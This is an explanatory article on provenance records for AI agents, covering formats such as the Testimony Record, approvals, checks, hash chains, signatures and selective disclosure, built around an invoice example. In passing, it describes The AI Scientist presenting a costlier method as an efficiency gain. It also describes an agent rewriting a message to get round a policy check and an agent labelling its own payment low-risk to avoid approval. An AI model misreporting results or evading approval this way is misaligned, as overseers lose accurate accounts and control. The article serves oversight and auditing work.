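# Verifiable provenance records for AI agents: recording what was read, checked and claimed without certifying safety

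## What an agent provenance record is, and how it differs from a log and a certificate

An agent provenance record is a machine-readable file describing a piece of work an AI agent did. It lists the sources the agent read, the checks that it or its operator ran, the authority it claimed to act under and the questions it left open. The file is structured so that an outsider, such as a customer, an insurer or a court-appointed expert, can test at least some of those entries without access to the system that did the work. Most of the formats date from 2026 and exist only as Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months, and submission does not mean the IETF endorses it.

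### Agents, harnesses and who keeps the account

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that works through a task by calling tools, reading data and acting on outside systems. A chatbot can draft a letter, while an agent can also look up the address, send the letter and file a copy. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list deleting files, issuing payments and crossing permission boundaries among agents' actions. They argue that safety testing before release cannot answer the questions people ask after such an action goes wrong.

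The model only requests tool calls. A surrounding program called the harness carries out each request, passes the result back and repeats the cycle until the task ends. The harness usually writes the log too. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log that the running software writes about itself, and the other thirteen keep nothing comparable. A language model read the source code for this audit and quoted the file and line for each verdict. A second vendor's model repeated the audit and also found no framework that keeps such a record.

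Other parties hold only part of the record of what an agent did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) explains that the deployer (the company that runs the agent and serves it to users) can in principle see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only the traffic with its own service. A bank, for example, has the payment instruction but not the emails that led to it. The deployer may also choose not to store its customers' inputs, to protect their privacy.

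When someone disputes an agent's action, the evidence tends to come from the party whose conduct is in dispute. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) calls this the first-party evidence problem. (SCITT, or Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust, is an IETF design for registering signed statements in a log that others can inspect.) The problem is worse when several companies' agents work in a chain. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Unless a record links the original request to each handover and to the final booking, the user cannot work out which of the three agents was at fault, or whom to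 ask for a refund.

### A constructed example

Suppose a furniture retailer receives an €18,000 invoice from a supplier for 400 chairs at €45 each, and asks its accounts agent to prepare the payment. The agent opens the supply contract, which fixes the price, requires delivery by 14 May and lets the retailer deduct 5 percent, or €900, if the chairs arrive late. It then opens an email from the supplier that gives the arrival date as 14 May, and another from the retailer's warehouse that gives it as 19 May.

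The agent multiplies 400 by 45 and finds that the invoice total is correct. It finds nothing to show which email has the right date, so it cannot tell whether the deduction applies. It asks the finance manager to approve a payment of €18,000.

Suppose the retailer and the supplier dispute the €900 months later. Someone will want to know whether the agent opened both emails, whether the manager knew about the conflicting dates, and whether a manager looked at the request or a setting in the harness approved it automatically. They may also want to know whether the retailer owed the full sum, which is a different sort of question.

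### Logs, records, receipts and judgements

An event log lists what a program did and when. For the invoice, it would contain four file reads, one calculation and one message to the manager, each with a time. A provenance record connects such events to the claims that depend on them. It would link the agreed price to the contract, cite the two emails as conflicting sources for the delivery date, mark the date as unresolved and name whoever approved the payment. *The Testimony Record* (Clifford, 2026) makes a similar distinction between logs, which record a program's actions, and its proposed format, which records what a system took to be true, what contradicted that and who let the system go ahead.

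A very thorough log could contain all of this in scattered form, so the line between a log and a provenance record is not sharp, but many logs leave out the parts that matter. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent whose first attempt to send an email fails a policy check, and which then rewrites the message and gets human approval. If the log shows only which customer records the agent looked up and the email it finally sent, an auditor cannot distinguish an ordinary run from an attempt to get round the policy. Kühlewind and Birkholz make a similar complaint about financial systems, whose logs typically show that a payment took place but don't link it to what the user wanted or who approved it.

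A receipt is a small signed record of one action or decision, such as the request to pay €18,000. Its signature lets a reader confirm which key issued it and that nobody has altered it since. Mih (2026), in *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, defines a receipt that includes the outcome of the attempt, so that blocked and timed-out actions are recorded as well as completed ones. Toraman states that a receipt can be valid even if the agent made a mistake, worked from false inputs or never brought about the effect that the receipt describes. Dogru (2026), in *Disclosure Evidence*, adds that in existing formats for data-access receipts, the party that accessed the data also issues the receipt and chooses which events to record.

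In an audit, people use the evidence available in such files to reconstruct what happened, compare it with a rule and assign responsibility. Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts on whether an agent followed a rule: it complied, it violated the rule, or the question is undecidable from the record. If the retailer requires a manager's approval for every payment above €10,000 but its records have no field for the approver, the auditor cannot decide whether the retailer kept that rule, however many other events the records contain.

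A certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that something meets a stated standard. It would normally cover the retailer's whole payment system, not one invoice for chairs. An assurance opinion is a reasoned conclusion, by someone accountable for it, that the evidence supports a stated claim, such as that the agent never releases money without approval. A legal review applies the law and the contract to the facts, in this case to determine whether the retailer owes €18,000 or €17,100.

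A provenance record can serve as evidence for all three of these judgements, but it does not contain their conclusions. The invoice record could be complete, unaltered and properly signed even if the retailer had paid €900 too much. The European Union's AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk systems, and the questions behind that law shaped the Testimony Record. Clifford likewise does not claim that using the format satisfies the Act, and leaves that judgement to the parties and their regulator.

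### Where the idea comes from

The oldest precursor of agent provenance records is tamper-evident logging. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a way to keep a log on a machine that an attacker might capture, so that the attacker could not read entries written before the capture or change them without detection. No security measure can protect entries written after the capture, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged this limit, which still applies to agents, in an earlier version of the work, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*.

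In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) drop the assumption that the logger starts out honest. In their model, an untrusted logger is the log's only author, and outside auditors repeatedly ask it to prove that old entries are still in place and that it has not shown different histories to different people. A harness that writes its own log resembles this logger, except that it usually has no such auditors. Even with auditors, the scheme protects entries only once they are in the log. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could insert garbage, which the log would preserve like any other entry.

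A separate line of work deals with provenance. *PROV-DM*, a data model from the web standards consortium W3C, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. An "agent" in this model is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, and need not involve AI. Software engineers applied the idea to their own supply chain. With in-toto, the party that performs each step of building a program signs a statement of what went in and what came out, and a companion scheme, SLSA, sets levels of protection for such statements. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) did something similar for pictures, video and other media with content credentials, which are signed data about a file's origin and later edits.

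*Trust by design* (Wee, 2026) explains that watermarks and authenticity checks work well for a finished media file, but they cannot show what an autonomous system did or under whose authority, which people also want to know. Chan and colleagues (2024) had already set out the main options for agents: identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, monitoring that flags problems as they happen, and activity logs, held by deployers and tool providers, for tracing the causes of an incident afterwards. They did not recommend immediate adoption, partly because they worried that once agents do much of what people used to do for themselves, a detailed log of an agent is close to a log of its user.

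### What agents added

An agent picks its own sources as it works, whereas a software build follows steps an engineer set in advance, and a photograph's history concerns one file. Nobody told the invoice agent to open the warehouse's email. If it had read only the supplier's, its request to the manager could have looked the same, and a record of the request alone would not show which emails it had read. The newer formats are therefore meant to record what the agent relied on as well as what it did.

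Agents also call tools and hand work to other agents, so their authority can change during a task. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want records to track permissions over time: the initial grant, any extra approval, each narrowing when an agent delegates, and the expiry. Current practice is far from this. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another. When several agents share a key, a service receiving a request can confirm that the key is valid but may be unable to identify which agent used it, or for whom.

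Approvals are weaker still, because the software that asks for permission often also records that permission was given. Clifford surveyed eight systems for building agents or managing their memory. Six of them take or control actions, and Clifford checked the five of those written by other people for a record naming the person, or the holder of a named role, who approved an action. Four had no such record, and Clifford could not tell whether the fifth did. An engineer who reads a request carefully and a script that approves everything would therefore leave identical records. The survey is small and Clifford is promoting a rival format, but the gap is clear and directly relevant to the retailer's finance manager.

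Developers can build agents to produce detailed records of their own activity automatically, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) identifies as an advantage over human employees. The paper is cautious about how much this helps, because agents act too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

### Four views and three disputes

People who design and use these records disagree about what they are for. Toraman takes the view that a record should claim only what it can show, because readers of a record that claims more cannot tell which parts are supported. Others write records to meet legal duties. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* (2026) addresses the record-keeping requirements of the EU's AI Act, and Gomes Marques's *Compliance Receipts Profile* (2026), judging by its title, also appears to be concerned with compliance.

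Another view is that a record should determine whether an agent may act or publish at all. The €18,000 would then stay in the bank until the record showed a named approver and a settled delivery date. In *The evidence.\* Family*, Msebenzi (2026) uses separate groups of formats for controlling an action beforehand and recording it afterwards. Some hold that people need a judgement of safety or legality from someone who answers for it, and that a record can only contribute evidence to that judgement.

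Three disputes recur in all these views. The first is whether to trust a record that the agent's own software wrote. The second is whether a record can settle a claim, such as the supplier's claim that the retailer knew the dates conflicted and agreed to pay in full. The third is whether readers will mistake a verified record for proof of safety. A finance manager who sees "verified" beside the invoice record might reasonably conclude that somebody has checked the delivery date.

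## What a record contains: sources read, checks run, authority claimed and questions left open

The proposed formats for agent provenance records use different names and layouts, but their contents overlap a good deal. Clifford's Testimony Record is useful to examine in detail because it is short and records disagreement and missing support. Other formats usually have fields for what it leaves out.

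A Testimony Record is a text file consisting of entries. Each entry is a JSON object, a common way of writing named fields and their values. It carries the version of the format, a type, an identifier that the system may never reuse and the time at which the system wrote the entry. The system never edits an entry. If a belief changes, it adds a later one. There are seven types:

| Entry type | What it holds |
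|---|---|
| scope | Whether the system takes or controls actions with effects outside itself |
| evidence | A source, where it came from and, ideally, a digest of its content |
| belief | One claim about one subject, its status and the evidence for it |
| conflict | Beliefs that disagree, and how anyone settled the disagreement |
| decision | A proposed action, its risk, who proposed it and whether it went ahead |
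| approval | The person who approved a decision, and how the system knew who that was |
| integrity | A digest computed over listed entries, so that later changes show |

"Belief" here means only what the system treated as true, and the format doesn't depend on whether language models really believe things. Clifford calls for each claim to be written as a fixed label, such as `delivered-by-14-may`, because software can compare two labels more reliably than two sentences.

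### Sources: fetched, shown to the model, and supporting the claim

An evidence entry must give the kind of source, such as a document, a message or a person's statement, and a stable identifier for it. An excerpt and a digest are both optional, but the digest is recommended because it can be used to detect later changes to a file. If someone at the furniture retailer edited the supply contract in June, a digest taken when the agent prepared the payment would no longer match the file.

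The record has no field for when the agent retrieved a source. The time on an entry is when it was written, and a harness could write all its entries at the end of a task. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), a paper about agents that search the literature and write research reports, gives each source a timestamp, identifier, address and excerpt. Another open format, described in limecloud's *Agent Evidence full documentation for LLMs*, adds the search query, the source's rank in the results and whether the agent selected or omitted it. When the agent omits an important source, the record should also include the reason, such as that the source was out of date or a duplicate. If the invoice agent had found a third email about the chairs and ignored it, a record in this format would include the reason.

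Even a source with a correct digest and retrieval time may have played no part in the agent's answer. The harness might fetch a forty-page contract but pass only the first ten pages to the model, to fit the model's limit on input length. If the late-delivery clause is on page 30, the record can truthfully list the contract as a source even though the model never received the clause. A record therefore needs to state which part of a source reached the model, as well as which file the harness opened.

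Text that reached the model may not support the claim that cites it. Rasheed and colleagues explain that research agents often find sources by topic similarity, so a search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" returns papers that refute the claim as well as ones that support it. They cite an evaluation called DeepTRACE, in which research agents' citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 percent, depending on the system. They go too far in arguing that larger models cannot solve the problem because a similarity score cannot represent contradiction. The score only determines what the agent fetches, and a capable model that reads a paper can still notice that it refutes the claim. But their argument shows why a list of retrieved sources is a poor substitute for a record of which sources support each claim.

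Several formats therefore label the link between a source and a claim. In Agent Evidence, a source can support a claim, support part of it, contradict it, qualify it or provide background. The supply contract supports the price of €45 per chair, and the warehouse's email contradicts the claim that the chairs arrived on time. Each label is the judgment of the person or program that applied it, often a language model, so a reader who needs to rely on a label should check it against the source.

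### Measuring whether claims have support

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of how easily a reader can audit an agent's claims. One of the cases behind these measures is a report by The AI Scientist, an early automated research system. The system was asked to reduce the computing cost of training a neural network without losing accuracy. Its method used 23 percent more computation and took 18 percent longer, yet the report presented it as an improvement in training efficiency because accuracy had risen. Outside evaluators spent hours working through the code and logs. The logs contained the commands and results, but no explanation of why higher accuracy counted as efficiency.

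*Provenance coverage* is the share of an agent's claims that have a complete path back to sources. *Provenance soundness* is the share of pairs of a claim and a cited source in which the source implies the claim. Software scores each pair from 0 to 1, and a pair counts if its score is above a threshold chosen for the field. *Contradiction transparency* is the number of contradictions between sources that the agent reported, divided by the number that exist among the sources it retrieved. *Audit effort* is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim, given its path and the cited sources.

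Suppose the invoice agent had told the manager that the price was €45, citing the contract; that the total was €18,000, citing the invoice; and that the chairs had arrived on time, citing the supplier's email. Coverage and soundness would both be 3/3, because each claim cites a source that, taken alone, supports it. But the agent had also read the warehouse's email and left it out, so contradiction transparency would be 0/1. Coverage and soundness would not reveal this problem, which could cost the retailer €900.

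The third measure also has a gap, because it covers only the sources the agent retrieved. If the agent had never opened the warehouse's email, it would have had no contradiction to report, and its poor search could have looked as good as an honest summary.

Rasheed and colleagues have not tested the measures on a working agent. Their only worked example is invented and has four sources and three claims about whether retrieved documents make a language model's long answers more accurate. In it, a system that hides its reasoning scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency, while one that records its reasoning scores 1.0 on all three. These scores illustrate the formulas but are not evidence that real systems can reach them. The example gives no figure for audit effort, the only measure that requires people. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps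 and sources in a claim's path as a quick substitute, but one dense legal clause may take longer to check than ten simple calculations.

Some practitioners object that ordinary logs are cheaper and good enough. Rasheed and colleagues reply that logs don't link claims to evidence, and the AI Scientist case supports this. Their reply about cost is weaker, because they cite studies in which graph-shaped memory made agents cheaper or better at their tasks, and these don't show that keeping records for auditors is cheap.

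### LEDGER: tracing a claim back through an agent's work

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes working software that draws such links for real agent sessions. The software runs alongside an unmodified agent and copies its transcript. An ordinary program splits the transcript into trace records of messages, tool calls and results. An AI model then groups these into units of work and larger phases, and connects them with labelled links. For example, a link can show that a step uses a file, that a test checks a change or that a result supports a claim. A reviewer can start at the agent's final claim and follow the links back to the original records.

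Kim and colleagues tried it on two sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. In the first, the agent cleaned hourly air-quality readings and described the typical daily pattern of pollution. The graph linked the reported pattern to a table and a plot, and those to the script that made them. It also recorded that the script had failed on its first run because an optional software package was missing, and that the agent had fixed the script.

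The second session shows more about checks. The agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks, that finds a shortest path through a given series of stops. After the first version passed its tests, the agent looked at how the library's other functions handle missing points in the network, added a safeguard with its own test, and ran the tests again. In its final message, the agent reported a single passing run. A reviewer could see from the graph that the first run had covered the basic function and that a separate test had covered the safeguard.

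The software's own designers ran both demonstrations, and they didn't measure whether reviewers found more errors with the graph or how often the model drew a wrong link. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that everything above the trace records is a model's interpretation and may be incomplete, unstable or wrong. They call the graph an audit aid, not a source of truth, and propose rebuilding the same session several times to check whether the links stay the same. *Soei* (2026), a design for recording the work of several coding agents, attaches a confidence value, the version of the inference method and the identifiers of the underlying events to every inferred link. Readers can at least see that software inferred the link and look up the events it used.

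### Checks: what ran, on what, and with what result

The Testimony Record has no entry type for a check. The agent's multiplication of 400 by 45 could be entered as "derived" evidence, but the record has no standard field for whether it passed. Agent Evidence handles checks better, recording each one's type, result and scope, the evidence it used, any problems it found and the time.

A check's result can be passed, failed, warning, skipped, not applicable or error. Separate values are necessary because neither a check that crashed nor one that nobody ran records a failure, so a reader who looks only for failures would take either for a pass. limecloud prohibits marking missing evidence as passed. The list has no value for "inconclusive", which would have been the result of checking the delivery date, since the check would have run correctly but found two dates and no basis for choosing between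 them. The closest value is probably "warning".

Coverage is the field readers need most and are most likely to overlook. "Invoice check: passed" could mean somebody checked the arithmetic, the price, the delivery date and the supplier's bank details, or only the arithmetic. The NetworkX session had the same ambiguity because one reported pass stood for tests of different behaviour.

Agent Evidence's fields for a check do not include the version of the checking program or the party that ran it, although the format's more general structure for activities and their participants could hold both. An auditor will often want both. If the retailer's test for duplicate invoices had a fault that version 1.3 fixed, the auditor needs to know whether version 1.2 checked this invoice. The party that ran the check matters because an agent's report that it checked its own sum is weaker evidence than the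 result of a separate program that the agent cannot alter.

A passed check is different from an approval. limecloud records the two separately, so a document can pass an automatic check of its structure while a human editor still asks for changes. A reviewer can approve something despite a failed check, but the record must then contain an explicit waiver.

### Authority: who proposed, who approved, and what they approved

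A decision entry in the Testimony Record names the type of action, who proposed it and its risk class (low, medium or high). It also records whether the system permitted the action and whether the action ran, with a reason for any refusal. The risk class must come from a source outside the model's control, such as company policy. Otherwise an agent could label its own payment low-risk and avoid the human approval that Clifford requires when a high-risk action goes ahead.

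The approval entry must name a human other than the proposer and give the source of that person's identity, such as a login session or a passkey. A name written by the model does not count. A reader still cannot confirm from the record alone that the approver's name came from a login session. Clifford argues for requiring the field anyway because a specific claim can be checked against the system's own logs and shown to be false, which is impossible if the record names nobody.

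Clifford's survey found that four of the five acting systems written by other people have no such named approver. The first version of the Testimony Record draft claimed that none of the eight surveyed systems records who approved an action. Clifford withdrew that claim in September 2026 because the survey did not support it. One of the other three systems, Clifford's own, does record the approver. Clifford gives that system no weight as evidence and found two defects in it during the survey.

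Even a named approver may not have authorised the action in the technical sense. Many online services use a standard called OAuth, in which an authorization server issues a permission, called a grant, and the agent receives a token to present to the service it wants to use. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies OAuth to agents. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft under a new name, usually shortened to AIMS. This gives it more standing than Clifford's draft, which is an individual submission, but it is still a work in progress.

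Suppose the retailer's harness displays "Approve payment of €18,000?" and the finance manager clicks "yes". Kasselman and colleagues state that such a confirmation is not authorization by itself and must be tied to a grant from the authorization server. For example, the agent could ask the server to send a request to the manager's phone. The manager would approve it there, and the agent would never handle the manager's password or other credentials.

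The harness draws the button, receives the click and writes the log, so a faulty or compromised harness could record a click that never happened. An authorization server identifies the manager itself and keeps its own log, and the bank can check the token before releasing any money. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for such phone requests fits poorly with mid-task approvals, and that this may need more design work.

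A grant does not always mean that a person approved something, because OAuth also lets an agent obtain a token on its own behalf, with no user involved. A record should therefore state which kind of grant the agent used and what it covered. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that authorization should be bound to the details of each action, such as the recipient of an email. On that view, a manager who gave general permission in January to pay suppliers has not approved this €18,000 payment. Zhao points out that the AIMS draft's minimum list of audit fields includes the action requested but omits such details. The Testimony Record has the same weakness, since a decision entry must give the type of action but need not give the amount or the payee.

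As one remedy, Kasselman and colleagues recommend a transaction token when a request passes through several services. The issuer can bind the token to one transaction and one amount. Someone who changed the amount from €18,000 to €180,000 along the way could not use the token for the larger sum.

Rampalli (2026), in *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules*, warns that a reference to an authorization shows only that the record's producer claims to have one. A reader must retrieve the authorization and check that it applies to the same action. Rampalli also distinguishes whether an agent had permission to act from why it believed it should and what it did. An agent could correctly make a permitted payment because of a message its own system had set aside as untrustworthy, and a record of only the permission and the payment would not show this.

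### Questions left open

The Testimony Record marks each belief as true, false, contradicted or unknown, as far as the system could tell. If the record is meant to explain what the system believed, it must also list the evidence for each belief, though the list may be empty. An empty list means that the system treated something as true without evidence.

Clifford allows this on the grounds that a system required to cite something will invent a source when it has none. The draft offers no experiment to support this claim, but language models do produce false citations, and requiring a source would plausibly encourage them. A system could also use the option to avoid citing sources. A record with an empty list for every belief would still follow the rules, though a reader would at least see that it explained nothing.

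When beliefs contradict one another, the record must keep all of them and add a conflict entry that names them. If the agent deleted the warehouse's date and kept the supplier's, the supplier's date would look like an ordinary, well-supported fact, and later readers could not tell that the system had reason to doubt it. When a conflict is resolved, everything already in the record stays, and the conflict entry must also state how and when it was resolved, who or what resolved it, and which belief they chose.

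Often nobody resolves the disagreement, and the resolution field holds `null`, JSON's notation for "no value". Clifford considers this a valid and often honest answer, because it is useful to know that a disagreement was still open when the system acted. If the format required a resolution, the invoice agent would have to choose a delivery date without grounds, and the retailer might later rely on that date as a finding.

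Agent Evidence applies a similar rule to all missing information. A fact may be unknown, unavailable, redacted, expired, not applicable or never collected, and none of these may be recorded as success. The paper also calls for separate statements of completeness for sources, claims, checks and other categories, since a record might include every source the agent used but no information about its tool calls.

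### The invoice written out as a record

The record below follows the Testimony Record format but omits the format version, the write time and each belief's author, and shortens the digests. In this example, the agent also assumed that the bank account on the invoice belonged to the supplier, which nothing it read could confirm, and the retailer then paid the full amount.

```
{"type":"scope", "id":"s1", "acts":true}

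{"type":"evidence", "id":"e1", "kind":"document",
 "source":"supply-contract", "digest":"sha256:8b1f...",
 "retrieved":"2026-06-02T09:00:04Z", "shown":"full"}
{"type":"evidence", "id":"e2", "kind":"document",
 "source":"invoice-0417", "digest":"sha256:c02e...",
 "retrieved":"2026-06-02T09:00:05Z", "shown":"full"}
{"type":"evidence", "id":"e3", "kind":"message",
 "source":"email-supplier-2291", "digest":"sha256:57d4...",
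 "retrieved":"2026-06-02T09:00:09Z", "shown":"full"}
{"type":"evidence", "id":"e4", "kind":"message",
 "source":"email-warehouse-8804", "digest":"sha256:e19a...",
 "retrieved":"2026-06-02T09:00:11Z", "shown":"full"}
{"type":"evidence", "id":"e5", "kind":"derived",
 "source":"calculation-1",
 "check":{"name":"invoice-total", "version":"1.2",
          "run_by":"accounts-agent", "input":"400 x 45",
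          "result":"passed"}}

{"type":"belief", "id":"b1", "subject":"invoice-0417",
 "proposition":"total-is-18000-eur", "polarity":"affirm",
 "state":"believed_true", "evidence":["e1","e2","e5"]}
{"type":"belief", "id":"b2", "subject":"chair-order",
 "proposition":"delivered-by-14-may", "polarity":"affirm",
 "state":"contradicted", "evidence":["e3"]}
{"type":"belief", "id":"b3", "subject":"chair-order",
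 "proposition":"delivered-by-14-may", "polarity":"deny",
 "state":"contradicted", "evidence":["e4"]}
{"type":"belief", "id":"b4", "subject":"invoice-0417",
 "proposition":"account-belongs-to-supplier",
 "polarity":"affirm", "state":"believed_true", "evidence":[]}

{"type":"conflict", "id":"c1", "subject":"chair-order",
 "proposition":"delivered-by-14-may",
 "sides":["b2","b3"], "resolution":null}

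{"type":"approval", "id":"a1", "decision":"d1",
 "approver":{"id":"finance-manager", "kind":"human"},
 "identity_source":"sso"}
{"type":"decision", "id":"d1", "action_type":"pay-invoice",
 "amount":"18000.00 EUR", "risk_class":"high",
 "risk_source":"policy",
 "proposed_by":{"id":"accounts-agent", "kind":"agent"},
 "verdict":"permitted", "executed":true,
 "inputs":["b1","b2","b3","b4"], "approval":"a1"}

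{"type":"integrity", "id":"i1", "scheme":"hash-chain",
 "digest":"sha256:3d90...",
 "covers":["s1","e1","e2","e3","e4","e5","b1","b2","b3",
           "b4","c1","a1","d1"]}
```

The fields `retrieved`, `shown`, `check` and `amount` are additions. Clifford allows extra fields but requires software to ignore any it does not recognise, so a standard checking program would ignore these four.

A reader can see that the agent opened both emails, that the delivery date was still in dispute when the payment went out and that nothing supported the bank account. The approval gives a name from the company's single sign-on system (`sso`) but no grant, so it may be only a click in the harness. The record also doesn't show what the manager saw before approving. The retailer could add the message sent to the manager as evidence, with its digest, so that anyone who later obtained the message could check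 whether it mentioned the conflicting dates. The record still wouldn't show whether the manager read it properly.

### Privacy and erasure

A detailed record can become a second copy of everything the agent read, including names in emails, prices and medical or financial details. Clifford's main solution is to store a digest instead of the content. Anyone who still has the warehouse's email can then show that it is the one the agent cited. *Soei* takes the same approach and stores no content in its event ledger. Mih's action capsules store digests in place of the model's reasoning and the raw data passed to and from tools.

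A Testimony Record can mark a removed excerpt with a `redacted` field, so that readers know the excerpt existed. Agent Evidence calls for a fuller account of what the producer removed, masked or summarised, why, who did it and when. It also treats a check as only partly covered if readers can no longer see the material the check depended on.

Digests protect long documents much better than short facts. Nobody can work backwards from a digest to a ten-page contract, but a delivery date in a known year has only 365 possible values. Anyone with the digest could compute the digest of every possible date in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. Amounts of money, yes-or-no answers and employee numbers have the same problem. Rampalli recommends adding a salt, a random value that goes into the computation with the data, so that nobody can test likely answers without knowing the salt.

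*Selective Disclosure Profile for Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026) describes in detail how a producer can hide fields in a record and later reveal them to chosen readers. For each field it wants to hide, the producer generates a separate 16-byte random salt, computes a digest from the salt, the field's name and its value, and puts the digest in the record in place of the field. To reveal the field, the producer gives the reader the salt, name and value, and the reader recomputes the digest to check that it matches the one in the record. A regulator could receive every field while a business partner received only the outcome. The producer must keep the salts for as long as anyone may need to verify the hidden fields.

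Selective disclosure also lets the producer show the checks that passed and hide the ones that failed. To limit this, Mih requires certain fields to always stay visible, including the decision, the time and whether a human was involved. The producer may still hide individual check results, but the reader's software must report how many are hidden.

Erasure is harder to reconcile with these records. Data protection law can require a company to delete personal data, but the value of an append-only record depends on nobody deleting anything. Clifford points out that rewriting the record destroys the assurance that nobody has altered it, while adding a note of the deletion but keeping the data deletes nothing. The draft does not resolve the conflict. It recommends only that a system be able to record a deletion without keeping what it deleted.

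Storing digests instead of content makes it easier to delete sources. The retailer could delete the warehouse's email, along with any salt it had used, and keep the evidence entry. But nobody could then prove what the email contained, and one side of the €900 dispute would lose its supporting evidence. Digests also help little with belief entries, which have to state what the system took to be true. If an agent recorded that a named customer was insolvent, that personal data would remain in the belief entry after the source was deleted.

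## How an outsider verifies that a record has not been changed

The invoice record ends with an integrity entry, `i1`, whose digest covers the thirteen entries before it. If the supplier obtains a copy of the record during the dispute over the €900, it can check, without access to the retailer's systems, whether anyone has altered the record since 2 June. How much the supplier can learn depends on what other parties kept at the time, and the check will not show whether the entries were true to begin with.

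### One form of the bytes, then a digest

A program computes a digest from bytes, and the same JSON entry can take many byte forms. `{"id":"s1", "acts":true}` and `{"acts":true,"id":"s1"}` mean the same thing to software that reads JSON, but they have different digests. The writer and the reader must therefore first put the record into one agreed form, called the canonical form. Clifford gives this rule for the Testimony Record:

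1. Take the entries that the integrity entry lists, in the order it lists them.
2. Write each one without unnecessary spaces and with its fields sorted by name, leaving out any field whose name begins with an underscore.
3. Put a single line break between entries.
4. Encode the text as UTF-8, the usual way of turning characters into bytes, and compute its SHA-256 digest.

The first entry of the invoice record becomes `{"acts":true,"id":"s1","type":"scope"}`. SHA-256 turns an input of any length into a 32-byte digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one letter of the input produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. The supplier can follow the four steps and compare its result with `i1`.

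The digest also covers the fields that the retailer added to the format, such as `shown`, even though a standard checking program otherwise ignores them. It doesn't cover fields that begin with an underscore, which are for readers' notes. Anyone can add or change these notes without affecting the digest, so a reader should not treat them as part of the evidence.

Numbers and accented letters also need rules. Programs may write the same number differently, such as 1 and 1.0, so Clifford excludes very large and very small numbers from covered entries, and Toraman allows only whole numbers. The invoice record avoids the problem by storing the amount as text. The letter é can be stored as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent. Toraman requires producers to use the first form, but forbids readers' software from converting the second to the first before computing a digest, because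 the signer signed the original bytes. Software must also reject an entry that gives the same field twice. Otherwise, one program could read an amount of €18,000 and another €17,100 from identical bytes.

A digest on its own gives little protection, because anyone who can edit the record can compute a new digest and put it in `i1`. The supplier would notice only if it had kept the old digest.

### Chaining and signing the entries

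A hash chain gives every entry its own digest, which also depends on the digest before it:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)

h_1  = H(h_0  || entry_1)     the scope entry, s1
h_2  = H(h_1  || entry_2)     the supply contract, e1
...
h_13 = H(h_12 || entry_13)    the decision to pay, d1
```

H is SHA-256, `||` joins two byte strings, and `h_0` is a fixed starting value. The last digest depends on all thirteen entries. The invoice record labels its scheme `hash-chain`, but Clifford's rule computes one digest over all the listed entries, whatever the label. A separate digest for each entry lets the harness protect entries as it writes them and lets a reader see where the first mismatch occurs.

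In Toraman's variant, each receipt contains the previous receipt's digest and a sequence number. The program computes each receipt's digest over all its fields except those that will hold the digest and the signature.

The producer then signs each digest with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In Toraman's format, the signed message consists of a 21-byte label that marks it as a receipt, followed by the 32-byte digest. The label prevents anyone from passing off the signature as one on a different kind of object. The supplier must get the public key from a source it trusts, since a forger could send a false record along with their own public key.

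Suppose a clerk at the retailer, who doesn't have the signing key, changes `shown` in entry 5 from `full` to `none`, so that the model appears never to have received the warehouse's email. The edit changes `h_5` and every later digest, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch at entry 5. The clerk could replace all nine affected digests, and an unsigned file would then look untouched. A signed file would still fail verification, because the clerk cannot sign the new digests. The same checks expose an entry that someone has inserted, moved or removed from the middle.

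### Deleting the end of the record

A forger needs no key to hide the decision to pay. If they delete `d1`, the other twelve entries still form an unbroken chain with valid signatures, because no digest depends on a later entry. The approval `a1` would then refer to a missing decision, which the Testimony Record forbids, so a careful forger would delete `a1` too. The remaining eleven entries look like the honest record of an agent that found two delivery dates and stopped.

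Toraman's remedy is a checkpoint, a small signed statement that gives the chain's name, the number and digest of its latest entry, and the time. If the retailer had sent the supplier a checkpoint for entry 13 on 2 June, the supplier would see at once that a file with eleven entries conflicts with it.

The checkpoint is useful only if another party holds it. If only the retailer held it, the retailer could withhold it along with the missing entries, or hand over a genuine older checkpoint from just after entry 11. Toraman's checkpoints have no expiry date, so the older checkpoint would still be valid.

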